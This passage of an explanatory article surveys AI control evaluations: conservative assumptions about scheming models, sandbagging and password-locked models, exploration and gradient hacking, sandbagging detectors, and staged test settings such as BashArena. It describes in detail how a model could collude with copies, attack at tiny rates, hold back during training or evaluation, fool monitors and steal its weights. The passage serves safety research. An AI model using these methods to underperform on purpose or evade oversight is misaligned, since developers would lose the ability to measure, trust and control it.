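Shlegeris thinks models could plausibly gain all these abilities while control is still useful. A model's training data may include news reports and papers about its developer's safety measures. The developer might also teach it about the company's software and strategy so that it works better, much as employees learn these things. The model can see some safeguards and could guess others by considering what a sensible developer would do. Shlegeris is much less sure about common signals. He sees no obvious reason why training would give a model of expert human ability this skill, but the task doesn't seem especially hard either.

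Efforts to remove scheming could also leave behind more capable schemers, because training against detected scheming mostly removes the schemers that are bad at hiding.

Another reason is that several of these abilities are very hard to measure. When a model might be hiding what it can do, evaluators usually train it on many examples of a task and then test it on new ones. This works for writing backdoors, because there are endless programs to test the model on. It doesn't work for acting at exact rates, because a neural network can easily learn to do something 0.01% of the time, so the training would probably succeed whether or not the model already had the ability. Training a model to find common signals might also create the skill. Planning against safeguards may require only a few insights, and once evaluators have taught the model those, they have no new ones left to test it on.

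Control evaluations are tractable partly because evaluators assume the model can coordinate and plan strategically, and measure only its ability to carry out a given attack. Because coordination and strategic planning are also capabilities, this assumption qualifies Shlegeris and Greenblatt's claim, in their 2024 essay for Redwood Research, that control is much easier to evaluate than alignment because it requires evaluating only capabilities.

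A developer that is allowed to argue that its model lacks these abilities can also more easily reach the answer it wants. It could run several weak experiments on coordination, planning and knowledge, then rely on the ones that happened to look reassuring. Shlegeris points out that this could happen by accident as well as by design. If everyone has to assume that models have these abilities, there is less to argue about, and a regulator could in principle name a single test for developers to pass.

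Cryptography has a similar rule. In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". In a control evaluation, the closest equivalent to a key is whatever the blue team decides at random during the run, such as which harmless-looking pieces of work to audit. The red team may know that auditors will check 2% of these pieces, but not which ones.

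Shlegeris cites a remark by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who had heard from a former official of the US National Security Agency that the agency assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin. Shlegeris doesn't think the analogy is perfect, because an AI developer may have much more control over what reaches its model than the United States had over what reached Moscow. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that AI testing has to allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically, or it will stop being informative about behaviour in deployment.

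### What the assumptions cost

Some safeguards work mainly because real models fall short of the assumptions, and a conservative evaluation gives them too little credit. Shlegeris names three that look like good value:

- Untrusted monitoring, in which one untrusted model checks another. It is easy to set up and probably works very well if the models can't collude, or sometimes choose not to.
- Probes that read a model's internal states for signs of an attack.
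- Searching for bad behaviour before deployment, as in the example of the 1,000 checked actions.

The evaluation especially underrates the last of these safeguards. In the low-probability experiments, the researchers calculated that an auditor would need to check at least 460,000 actions to have a 99% chance of catching a model that acts as rarely as the GPT-5 family can. A developer who assumes that every model can do this would have little reason to check a few thousand actions, even though that would be enough for many models. Shlegeris suggests that developers dealing with dangerously capable models should mostly keep the conservative assumptions but use judgement to give such safeguards some extra weight. That is sensible, but it brings back some of the discretion the assumptions were supposed to remove.

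The assumptions can also include calculations that the model could not do. Griffin and colleagues modelled a deployment with 1,000 programming problems, in which a trusted model rated each solution for suspiciousness and a person could review 2% of them. The untrusted model saw only the current problem, so its strategy was a single number, the probability of inserting a backdoor. For a fixed set of simple safeguards, safety is a degree-1,000 polynomial in that probability, and the model is assumed to attack at exactly the rate that minimises safety.

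In another Redwood project, on adapting safeguards during deployment, the researchers had to run a complicated numerical optimisation on graphics processors to find the equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy. Shlegeris calls it "basically absurd" to think that a model could do this in its head, but he knows of no equally principled alternative to assuming that the model picks the best available strategy. If researchers assumed a weaker attacker, they would have to choose how weak, and their safeguards could easily end up working only against that particular attacker.

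The conservative assumptions don't settle which models to trust either. Shlegeris calls the methods for deciding this very messy, and doubts that the idea of a trusted model is robust enough to rely on once control becomes important. The assumptions also don't settle how far the red team may go. If it searches automatically for inputs that fool any monitor and teaches them to the attack policy, that policy may be much more capable than any real schemer. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* describes a researcher's attempt to work out a complete safety argument based on control. He found that every step depended on judgement calls, such as the choice of test tasks, and he stopped thinking of an evaluation as a procedure that takes a red team and some safeguards and produces a reliable bound on risk.

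By 2025, Shlegeris thought that about half of control research should make the conservative assumptions. He was less enthusiastic about them than he had been a year earlier, mostly because he had come to doubt that AI companies would ever publish safety arguments clear enough for outsiders to check. The assumptions are most useful in such arguments. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that he had "updated drastically downward" on how much AI companies have the time or appetite to do. He thought it more than 50% likely that, if AI surpassed human abilities within five years, no leading company would have a plan that demonstrably kept the risk of catastrophe below 1% a year.

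If companies aren't going to meet that standard, a safeguard that would stop only a clumsy schemer is more valuable than the strict method implies, because the first dangerous schemers might be clumsy. Shlegeris thinks it plausible that the earliest catastrophic risk will come from models that lack some of the abilities on his list.

He also regretted that Redwood had used "control" both for the general aim of reducing the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model and for the specific test that makes these assumptions. He proposed calling such tests "black-box plan-conservative control evaluations". "Plan-conservative" means that the evaluators make cautious assumptions about the model's planning but measure how well it carries out plans. "Black-box" means that they judge the model by what it does, without relying on an understanding of its internals. Most researchers still use the shorter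 name, "control evaluations".

### Matching the red team to the model

A developer could instead give the red team only the abilities the model has. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, and its co-authors proposed this in 2025. They reasoned that near-term models are unlikely to find the best response to a set of safeguards, so developers can use what they know about a model's limits to design cheaper safeguards. UK AISI's *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents* describes a scale of AI control levels (ACLs), from ACL-0, where models are incapable of competent scheming, to ACL-5, where they are vastly better at it than people. As models move up the scale, developers would need more sophisticated safeguards and evaluations.

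Suppose, with invented figures, that a set of safeguards scores 95% when the red team is not allowed to coordinate copies of the model and 70% when it is. A developer who has shown that the model can't coordinate may report 95%. If the developer is only 80% sure that it can't, the weighted average is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70, or 90%. At 50%, it is 82.5%. Using either the 95% score or an average makes the safety claim depend on evidence about coordination as well as on the control evaluation, and an error in that evidence makes the safeguards look better than they are. Under the conservative assumptions, an error about coordination could only make them look worse.

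The developer therefore has to prove that the model can't do something, and a failed attempt is weak proof of that. In the quiz experiment, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never used each other's answers while the prompt forbade sharing, but they did so in 55% of possible cases when Tan and colleagues removed the rule. The first result alone might have suggested that the copies couldn't coordinate, when they were following an instruction. Two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever used the wiki even without the rule, which doesn't show whether they were unable to coordinate or just didn't try.

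Small changes in the prompt can also make an apparent inability disappear. In *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities*, the researchers asked GPT-5 Mini to take an action 0.1% of the time in a coding task. It took the action 5.67% of the time without a hint and 0.15% of the time with a minimal one. A schemer in deployment might think of the same idea without the hint, so the higher rate is less reassuring than it looks.

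The proof also has to cover the conditions of the real deployment. Tan and colleagues used the behaviour of pairs of copies to predict how much larger groups would collude. For groups of up to 16 copies, the median error was 2 percentage points. From 32 copies upwards, four of the five models colluded more than predicted, because copies had begun to respond to what many others had written. A developer that tested coordination on pairs and then ran hundreds of copies would probably underestimate how much they coordinate.

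A proof about one model may have to be redone for a new one. At a target of 0.01%, GPT-4o mini missed by more than 1,000 times the target, while GPT-5 Mini, from the next generation, missed by about the size of the target. General ability isn't a safe substitute for testing each skill. Across 14 models in the quiz experiment, collusion didn't rise with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, though Shlegeris thought that, without research advances, evaluators could do little better than look at a model's general performance and guess.

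A developer might find it easier to prove that a model can't use an ability undetected. The models that held very low rates needed written reasoning to do so, so a monitor that reads the reasoning could catch them. The safety argument would then depend on the reasoning staying readable and on someone checking it. A control evaluation can test at least the checking.

UK AISI says more research is needed on the link between a model's measured abilities and the evaluation it needs. It also says that existing approaches to control won't be enough at ACL-5, where effective control would require fundamental breakthroughs.

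## Making sure the model is tested at full strength

Redwood Research uses the term "red-team competitiveness" for the requirement that the attack policy be at least as good at attacking as a real scheming model would be. Suppose the attack policy gets past the safeguards in 2% of its attempts, but the same model would manage 15% if it were attacking on its own behalf. The developer would then underestimate the model's success rate by a factor of more than seven, and couldn't detect the mistake from the results.

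A model may underperform in a control evaluation because its plan is poor, because it is sandbagging, or because nobody has found the prompt or training that brings out its ability. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that a monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.8% when they changed only the strength of the attack policy.

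In *On requiring very good capability evaluations*, an online discussion of the control agenda, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the attack policy has to compete only with "self-elicitation", meaning the performance the model could get out of itself on a real attempt, without practice. It doesn't have to reach the best performance anyone could get out of the model. During a real attempt, the model would also have to avoid looking suspicious, which might rule out written reasoning. The model may have abilities that neither it nor its developers can use, but those aren't dangerous until someone can use them. Greenblatt still expects elicitation to be the main technical difficulty with control evaluations.

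### Standing in for a person and standing in for a model

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates how much harm a person could do by prompting or modifying a model. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how much harm the model might do because something in its deployment inputs triggers behaviour that the testers never saw. If the model is sandbagging, any clue that the test is over could trigger such behaviour.

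In both cases the developer replaces someone or something untrusted with a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous. When the stand-in replaces a person, the developer can compare labour and skill. Clymer's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably outnumbers the lone terrorists it represents and has more skilled members. If someone publishes a better way of prompting the model, both groups can read about it. (Clymer assumes that the model and its surroundings stay fixed. If they change, the developer has to repeat the evaluation from time to time.)

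In a control evaluation, the stand-in replaces the model, so no such comparison is possible. Although a developer can count contractors, they can't tell from a failed attack how hard the model was trying.

### Arguing that the model isn't holding back

Clymer sets out the argument a developer would need. Either the model is unlikely to be underperforming, or else two things are true of the training that the developer used for elicitation:

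- It covers the underperformance. If the model would hold back on the test tasks, it would also hold back on the training tasks.
- It removes the underperformance that it covers. Holding back has to earn the model a worse score in training, and training has to respond by changing the model.

A model may underperform without meaning to hide what it can do. It may be reluctant to carry out harmful requests, or, when asked to fool a monitoring tool, it may imitate what a person would say instead of working out how to do it. Developers often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, trained to follow instructions without refusing. If the model is reluctant about dangerous tasks in general, including a few of them in that training will probably fix the problem. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to deal with because a model could confine it to the handful of tests that matter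 most.

Three kinds of evidence could suggest that a model isn't sandbagging: it is unable to think of the strategy, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones in the usual way. If a model sandbags on only a few tasks, its low scores on them may look odd, but if it sandbags on many, it has to keep doing so while a large number of engineers work to improve its performance on them. Sandbagging is hardest to detect on unfamiliar abilities. For instance, nobody knows how good a model should be at manipulating its own internal states, so a low score wouldn't surprise anyone.

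The argument that a model can't think of sandbagging has weakened the most of the three since Clymer wrote, when models could barely do this kind of deceptive reasoning. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) gave 12 frontier models a virology test and files describing the training they were supposedly going through. A judge model looked for exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain actions during reinforcement learning so that training never reinforces them. It found this in 17.9% of runs when the files gave the least information and in 23.3% when they gave the most. Many models reasoned about the training without acting on it, and Jang and colleagues conclude that current models lack the natural propensity to exploration hack. But a developer could hardly argue that frontier models are unable to think of it when the judge found it in about one in five runs.

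*Red vs Blue, but for Evals* (2026), an essay that applies control methods to evaluations themselves, predicts that results from prompting alone will soon be too weak to support any safety argument or deployment decision. It also notes that models have so far shown little sign of hiding their abilities and have more often exaggerated the quality of their work.

### Password-locked models

A developer who can't rule out sandbagging can train the model to do the task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce examples of good work. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and training reinforces those that score well. *Red vs Blue, but for Evals* arranges the methods by how hard they are to resist:

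| Method | What the developer needs | How a model could resist |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Nothing beyond the task | Recognise the test and hold back |
| Reinforcement learning | An accurate way to score attempts | Exploration hacking |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Good examples that resemble the test tasks | Gradient hacking, or interfering with how training changes it |

To find out whether training recovers a hidden ability, researchers need a model that certainly has one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models by training them on two kinds of example:

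problem → a weak model's answer

password + problem + password → a strong model's answer

Anyone without the password would see only the weak performance. In the coding experiment, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. The researchers tried to recover the ability without the password, then used the password to check how much they had missed. The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

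Supervised fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their real ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this result weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used examples from an earlier version of Claude.

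Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors, but did much worse in maths. The weak model that the locked model imitated in maths was so bad that the locked model rarely produced a good solution for training to reinforce.

The researchers had added the lock at the end of training, so it might have been superficial. To check, they trained some very small models on a toy problem with the lock in place from the start. These models could still be unlocked, but doing so took two to four times as much data.

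### When the training tasks differ from the test

Training can't correct underperformance that never appears in the training tasks. If the developer randomly splits a large set of similar tasks into training and test sets, a model that underperforms on the test tasks will almost certainly underperform on some of the training tasks too. A random split works for thousands of coding problems, but it can fail when there are few tasks. Clymer gives an example with ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms only on the task about colluding with other copies of itself, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set and the model is never trained on it.

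*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) shows that how well training recovers a hidden ability can depend on the training task. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic built two password-locked models, Cedar and Oak. Without the password, Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on a set of hacking puzzles. Training Cedar on one worked science question raised its score by 17 percentage points on the hacking puzzles and by 41 at tic-tac-toe. Training Oak on other tasks barely improved its hacking, but training it on one worked hacking puzzle fully restored the ability.

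This qualifies an encouraging result from 2024. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a model in one subject also improved its performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. But their models underperformed in all of those subjects, so training in any one of them could correct the underperformance. Oak underperformed only on the hacking puzzles, so training it on other tasks had no underperformance to correct.

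A model could also hold back only under certain conditions. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fail maths questions when the prompt mentioned an audit. They then tried to restore the ability with 50 correct solutions that didn't mention an audit. Accuracy on prompts that did mention one fell from 4% to 1%.

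Even if the tasks are identical, the model may be able to tell training from the test by who wrote the text. During supervised fine-tuning it predicts text that a person or another model wrote, and during the test it continues its own. Clymer points out that models often notice words they would have been unlikely to choose. A scheming model could therefore try its best to predict good answers in training and go back to writing bad ones in the test. To make this harder, evaluators can build examples that switch at irregular points between the model's own text and a person's. They can also be suspicious if the model becomes much better at predicting good answers than at producing them.

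### When nobody can recognise good work

Training can get a model to do its best only if graders can tell its best work from worse work, or if people can write examples that match its best work. Neither condition would hold for a model far beyond human ability, but Clymer thinks both could also fail for less capable models on particular skills. For example, a model that is unremarkable overall might be able to identify the author of an anonymous account from the writing style, and a tester in a hurry wouldn't think to check for that.

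Copying people can also be the wrong way for a model to do a task. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants, so a model trained to work like the humans might do worse. Developers do have one advantage, which is that a person can spend a week evaluating or improving something that an agent produced in five minutes.

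*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) tested what developers can do when the supervisor is much weaker than the model. A red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers to olympiad maths, science and programming questions. A blue team tried to recover its ability using GPT-4o-mini or the even weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the supervisor.

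The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* reports that supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's answers recovered 85% to 94% of the model's performance, but fine-tuning on Llama's answers recovered only 40% on maths. Ten verified correct answers were enough to recover 83% to 99%. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the supervisor. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99%, even with Llama as the supervisor. The fine-tuning broke the model's pattern of wrong answers, so it began to produce correct ones that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

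The combination worked much less well when the red team gave the model a way to tell training from deployment, because the model could then answer correctly during training and sandbag again afterwards. With Llama as the supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in maths and from 99% to 60% in science. A control evaluation has the same problem, since its result is useful only if the effort the model learned to make in training carries over to the attack runs.

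### Exploration hacking and interference with training

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior the model tries. Suppose a developer has the model make 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems. If one attempt in 100 is good, training has about 160 good attempts to learn from. If the model keeps the rate down to one in a million, the chance of seeing even one good attempt is 1.6%. Some common training methods score each attempt against the others at the same problem, so if all 16 are equally bad, the model learns nothing from that problem.

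Jang and colleagues showed that a model can resist in this way, at least if it is trained to. On one set of programming tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model that had only been told to underperform regained its full ability within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while a version trained to underperform stayed well below that level for more than 500 steps. On another set, a model normally passed about 65% of tests, but only about 20% when it saw a sign that the task came from a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the 20% figure, and the model still performed normally on tasks without the sign.

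Supervised fine-tuning quickly overcame the same models' resistance. About 100 steps on good solutions from a much smaller model restored even the most resistant version to its normal level. Resistance was also harder on tasks with partial credit, because different attempts passed different tests, so training could favor the better ones. A red team that has to rely on reinforcement learning should therefore start with some supervised examples, even mediocre ones, and score attempts as finely as it can.

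As a simple remedy, Clymer also proposes that people suggest strategies and check that the model tries them properly. If an attempt is suspiciously bad, a person can write a better one and train the model on it. This is itself a control problem, since the developer is again trying to get good work from a model that may be resisting.

A model can't defeat supervised fine-tuning just by avoiding good answers, because the developer supplies them. It would have to interfere with the training process itself. In one speculative form of gradient hacking, the model would fail badly whenever its goals start to change, so that training moves away from the change. Clymer is unsure whether this could work at all and thinks it would take very advanced introspection. Adding noise to the model or training only parts of it might disrupt the attempt. *Red vs Blue, but for Evals* also ranks gradient hacking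 low among its practical concerns.

Clymer worries more about mundane ways this training could fail. A developer may not be able to afford enough good examples. If a model sandbags on one training task in 1,000, correcting this would raise its average success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training might never correct it. This kind of training may also not work for some abilities. For example, a future model might learn on the job for a month at a time, even though its developers had only trained it on tasks lasting a few days. They might then have no practical way to train it to show what it can do over a month.

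### Detecting sandbagging

A red team doesn't need to know whether the model was sandbagging if training would have removed the sandbagging anyway. This helps because sandbagging has turned out to be harder to detect than to remove.

Taylor and colleagues mixed Cedar and Oak with three harmless models and asked a blue team to find the sandbaggers. The harmless models could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might attract suspicion. After 160 person-hours, during which it could not train the models, the blue team had classified one of the five correctly. It had flagged all three harmless models, including a copy of a weak reference model with extra layers that did nothing. After another 80 person-hours with training allowed, it had classified two correctly. It caught Cedar because training on a single example raised the model's scores so much, but it ran out of time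 before trying the same on Oak's hacking puzzles.

Jang and colleagues had more success. Monitors reliably distinguished their exploration hackers from models that were simply less capable, even from the final answers alone. But the exploration hackers had learned to reason explicitly about underperforming, and nobody had revised them to evade the monitors.

Soopal and colleagues adapted their sandbagging model to their detector twice, and the detector's score fell from 0.978 to 0.560, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Another type of detector, which reads the model's internal states, flagged 99% of examples from models with harmless extra training because it had learned to recognise extra training in general. If a detector has been tested against only one fixed sandbagger, a finding of no sandbagging is therefore weak evidence that the attack policy is doing its best.

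### When training teaches the skill

Elicitation can also go too far and give the model an ability it didn't have. Showing Oak one worked example raised its score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 percentage points, but giving it the password raised the score by only 13. A developer who took the whole increase as hidden ability would have estimated the sandbagging at nearly three times its real size. One of the harmless models gained 10 points on difficult science questions. At tic-tac-toe, many models scored nearly 100% after seeing one winning game, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves.

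As with acting at exact low rates, the problem is worst for skills that are easy to teach. Clymer's example is behaving badly whenever the date 2024 appears in the prompt. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to do this. The developer could make the training tasks less like the test, but the training would then miss a model that sandbags only on the test.

In principle, a model "really" had an ability before fine-tuning if it would have found that ability by itself in deployment (self-elicitation). Otherwise, the fine-tuning taught it the ability. Nobody knows how to measure self-elicitation, though, and future models may be much better at it than current ones. *Red vs Blue, but for Evals* treats over-elicitation as a fairly minor concern because fine-tuning is tiny compared with the training before it and mostly brings out existing abilities, though it accepts that there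 are exceptions.

Too much elicitation is a safer mistake than too little, because the measured risk is still an upper limit, though a loose one. The developer ends up with stricter safeguards than the model requires. Managers may also dismiss an alarming result because the red team trained the model to produce it. And training a model in a dangerous skill creates a more dangerous model, which the developer then has to contain.

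### What artificial sandbaggers leave out

In all these experiments, researchers made the models underperform on purpose. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule, but a real schemer might decide when to hold back by reasoning about its situation. Training might affect the two differently. Researchers had also specially trained the locked models in the skills they were hiding, which may have made those skills easier to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out both differences in 2024, and Taylor and colleagues warn that capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from real sandbaggers.

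A recovery can also happen for the wrong reason. In *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning*, some models underperformed because their system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) told them to. Training restored their performance, but only because it had damaged their ability to follow the system prompt. That damage would not stop a model that had its own reasons to sandbag. Ryd and colleagues' models had been trained to sandbag, but they also responded to a system prompt, so some of their recovery may have had the same cause.

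Clymer thinks that testing a few very different kinds of artificial sandbagger would answer much of this objection. Theory gives good reason to expect training to work, because learning not to sandbag is a simple change that doesn't take many examples. If training does work against several unrelated ways of underperforming, it matters less whether any of them closely resembles real sandbagging.

More varied sandbaggers wouldn't help with an ability that nobody can elicit. Researchers need to see a model's full performance before they can build a password-locked version that hides it and test whether they can get it back. Persuasion is a likely example of an ability they can't elicit. A developer can ask a model for persuasive messages, but can't easily test thousands of them on real people, and so has no score to train on. The developer would have to guess the model's ability from related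 skills, or from earlier models that were probably not sandbagging. A model might also sandbag the stress test itself by hiding its ability to interfere with training, which the test has to elicit.

### The strategy nobody tried

A commenter in *On requiring very good capability evaluations* objects that the exercise favours the attacker, because the model can defeat the developer by using "just one thing that we haven't looked for". The commenter wants to be 99.9% sure, rather than 70% sure, that the red team has covered everything.

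Greenblatt replies that the red team doesn't have to find every strategy. Suppose N strategies look equally good in advance, and the red team finds all but one. If the safeguards stop every strategy it tries, they will very likely stop the last one too. This inference requires safeguards that work in general, rather than patches for the particular attacks the red team found. A blue team could check this by not looking at some of the strategies until the safeguards are final.

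Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how strong this argument is. If n strategies have all failed, the chance that the next one fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming that it comes from the same pool and that every failure rate was equally likely beforehand. After 19 failed strategies, the chance is about 95%, and reaching 99.9% would take 998. A developer who understands why the safeguards work can be more confident than this, but counting failed attacks alone won't satisfy the commenter.

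Greenblatt also argues that an unguarded strategy is dangerous only if the model picks it. If the safeguards stop 19 strategies out of 20 and the model doesn't know which one they miss, it has a 95% chance of being caught on its first try. This argument is reasonable for real models, but an evaluator who conservatively assumes that the model knows exactly which safeguards are in use can't rely on it, because that model would choose the unguarded strategy.

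Both replies are weakest against strategies that people are unlikely to think of. The 19 strategies a red team has tested all came from people, so they are a poor sample of what a model might think of, and testing 1,000 more of the same kind would hardly help. The model also doesn't have to be superhuman in general. Another participant in the discussion observes that it needs only one superhuman strategy that works in one dangerous situation.

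Greenblatt estimates a 10% to 20% chance that the first AI systems useful enough to transform the economy or research will have an ability so unlike anything people would think of that the safeguards fail to generalise to it. He expects that there would be warning signs. For a developer who thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is scheming, this adds about 1% to 2% of overall risk that no amount of ordinary red-teaming would remove.

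Safeguards can depend less on the red team's imagination if they cover places that every plan has to pass through. One commenter compares this to putting detectors between the two fences of a prison, which catch anyone escaping on foot, however they got out of the building. An AI developer can guard against theft of a model's weights in a similar way, since the files have to leave through a limited number of connections. Such a place is much harder to find when the danger is that the model will talk a reviewer into approving something.

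## Building test tasks where harm is staged and scored

Evaluators can't run an attack policy on a company's real systems because, as Olmo and colleagues point out, it might cause the harm they want to measure. A working copy of those systems would be safer, but building one can be expensive or impossible, especially if the model's work depends on many outside services. Evaluators instead ask the model to do something harmless that is about as difficult as the real harm, and they set up an independent way to check whether it succeeded.

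Redwood Research compares this to security inspections at nuclear power plants. Inspectors estimate how well the defences would hold against particular attacks, such as vehicle bombs arriving by land and water at once, without attacking a running plant. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds drills for this purpose. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, inspectors first work through attack scenarios on a mock-up of the site. A mock attacking force with simulated weapons then tries to reach the safety equipment and pretend to destroy it. A second guard force takes part in the drill while the plant's normal guards stay on duty. Members of the US Special Operations Forces independently evaluate the attackers' performance, because a drill against weak attackers would be of little use.

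The drill stops long before any release of radiation. It shows whether attackers could reach the equipment, and engineers can separately work out what would happen if the attackers destroyed it.

Redwood also proposes simulating AI attacks in parts. For each strategy the red team suggests, a judge decides what to measure, where to measure it, what harmless outcome will represent the catastrophe, and how to adapt the safeguards to the test. If the worry is that a model will steal its own weights (the files that make up the trained model), the judge might use virtual machines with no internet connection and count sending a large dummy file to a particular machine on the local network as theft. The blue team then has to guard against transfers to that machine as it would against a real leak.

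Evaluators combine the measurements in a mathematical model of the whole attack. Suppose (with invented figures) that an attack has three stages, and that the AI gets through them undetected 30%, 40% and 50% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds in 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%, of attempts. To test the third stage, which the AI would otherwise reach in only 12% of runs, evaluators can start it from a state in which the first two have already succeeded. The estimate depends on that state being realistic, so if a real attack would have left suspicious traces by then, the evaluators have to include them.

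### Choosing a stand-in and scoring it

A good stand-in keeps most of what makes the real harm difficult. For example, developers might worry that a model could gain control of a server and then do subtle damage. The test could instead require the model to gain control of the server and delete a particular file. Gaining control is the hard part in both cases, so a model that can do one can probably do the other, and a missing file is easy to spot. It is much harder to find a stand-in for research advice that is slightly worse than the model could have given, because the hard part is making the advice worse without anyone noticing.

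Evaluators have several ways to give the scorer information that the safeguards lack. They can hide a useless secret in the system, as organisers of hacking contests do, so that anyone who produces it must have got past the defences. They can also withhold expertise from reviewers. To test whether reviewers can oversee work on string theory, evaluators could forbid them to consult string theorists and then have string theorists grade the results. For political forecasts, reviewers could see only what people knew before some past date, while the scorer checks what happened.

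If no such information exists, the same human auditors may have to serve as both safeguard and scorer. An attack that fools them is then left out of the results, because they neither catch it nor count it as a success. Redwood corrects for this by measuring how often the auditors miss attacks on similar tasks that do have an independent scorer. If they miss a fifth of the harmful acts on those tasks, 8 recorded successes probably mean about 10 real ones.

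A red team that trains its attack policy against the scorer will tend to find harmless acts that the scorer wrongly counts as harm. This makes the safeguards look worse than they are, which is safer than the opposite error. If satisfying the scorer is harder than doing the real harm, the evaluation will overstate safety.

This is one reason to have a program check the result where possible. In LinuxArena, Olmo and colleagues compared such checks with the judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the record of each attack and had access to the code and the scoring rules. The model was very good at telling successful attacks from failed ones, but it overestimated the average success rate by 3.7 percentage points.

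### What a control setting needs

*Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control research*, a 2025 Redwood essay, says that much of the difficulty in this research is in building the control settings rather than devising the safeguards and attacks. Both teams are trying to win, so either will exploit a flaw in the setting if it helps. Redwood's *BashArena and Control Setting Design* (December 2025) lists four requirements for a control setting.

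The main tasks have to be hard enough that the untrusted model does better than the trusted one. Otherwise, the blue team could give all the work to the trusted model and be perfectly safe without losing any performance. Evaluators could create this performance gap by choosing a very weak trusted model, but weak models have trouble following basic instructions, so this would rule out some promising safeguards.

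Usefulness is measured on a scale from 0, the trusted model's performance, to 1, the untrusted model's. A small gap between the two is enough to define the scale, but it magnifies measurement errors. If the models complete 40% and 70% of the work, an error of 2 percentage points in measuring how much work is completed under a set of safeguards changes the usefulness score by about 0.07. If they complete 40% and 44%, the same error changes the score by 0.5, and evaluators would need far more runs to tell good safeguards from bad ones.

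The main tasks should also require the same access as the side tasks. In Ctrl-Z, an earlier Redwood project, the side task involved the internet but few of the main tasks did. A blue team could therefore have made the model declare every command that needed the network, and checked those commands closely. This would be a good safeguard when the model rarely needs the internet, but Redwood wants to study deployments in which such simple measures fail.

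Both teams will also look for loopholes in the scoring. If the side task were simply to insert a security vulnerability, the red team would look for the most trivial flaw that might count, since it would also be the least suspicious. Main tasks need robust scoring because many safeguards change how the model does its work, and a blue team could otherwise end up with safeguards that raise the score without preserving the work. (Monitoring followed by an audit is an exception, because changing the monitor doesn't affect how well the model does the main task.)

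Finally, honest models should never complete a side task by accident. Redwood is studying what it calls high-stakes control, in which an auditor who looks at an attack can be certain that it was one. If honest models sometimes did the same thing by mistake, catching a model doing it would be much weaker evidence that it was attacking. This requirement conflicts with the aim of giving the red team many ways to attack, because each additional way to complete a side task makes it more likely that an honest model will complete it by accident.

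For a deployment of 1,000 tasks, Redwood suggests a limit of about one accident per million tasks. Confirming a rate that low would take an impractical number of test runs, so evaluators mostly have to rely on choosing acts that would not be part of honest work.

### BashArena

Redwood built BashArena around four such acts: downloading and running malware, sending secret data to an outside server, giving an unauthorised user full administrator rights, and disabling the firewall. The 637 main tasks are system administration and programming jobs, such as recording a machine's processor usage, backing up databases and fixing memory problems. A model needs about 50 rounds of tool calls, on average, to complete one. Researchers can run BashArena through ControlArena, a software library that UK AISI created so that researchers don't have to build the infrastructure for every experiment from scratch.

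Redwood's researchers wrote the side tasks by hand, then had a language model generate the main tasks through repeated rounds of criticism and revision. One criterion was that each main task should require enough access to make at least one side task possible. Language models are much cheaper than human contractors but make more mistakes. Redwood could accept this because it only needed the control setting to show that the untrusted model outperforms the trusted one. Measuring how capable each model is, as a benchmark of general ability must, requires much more careful checking.

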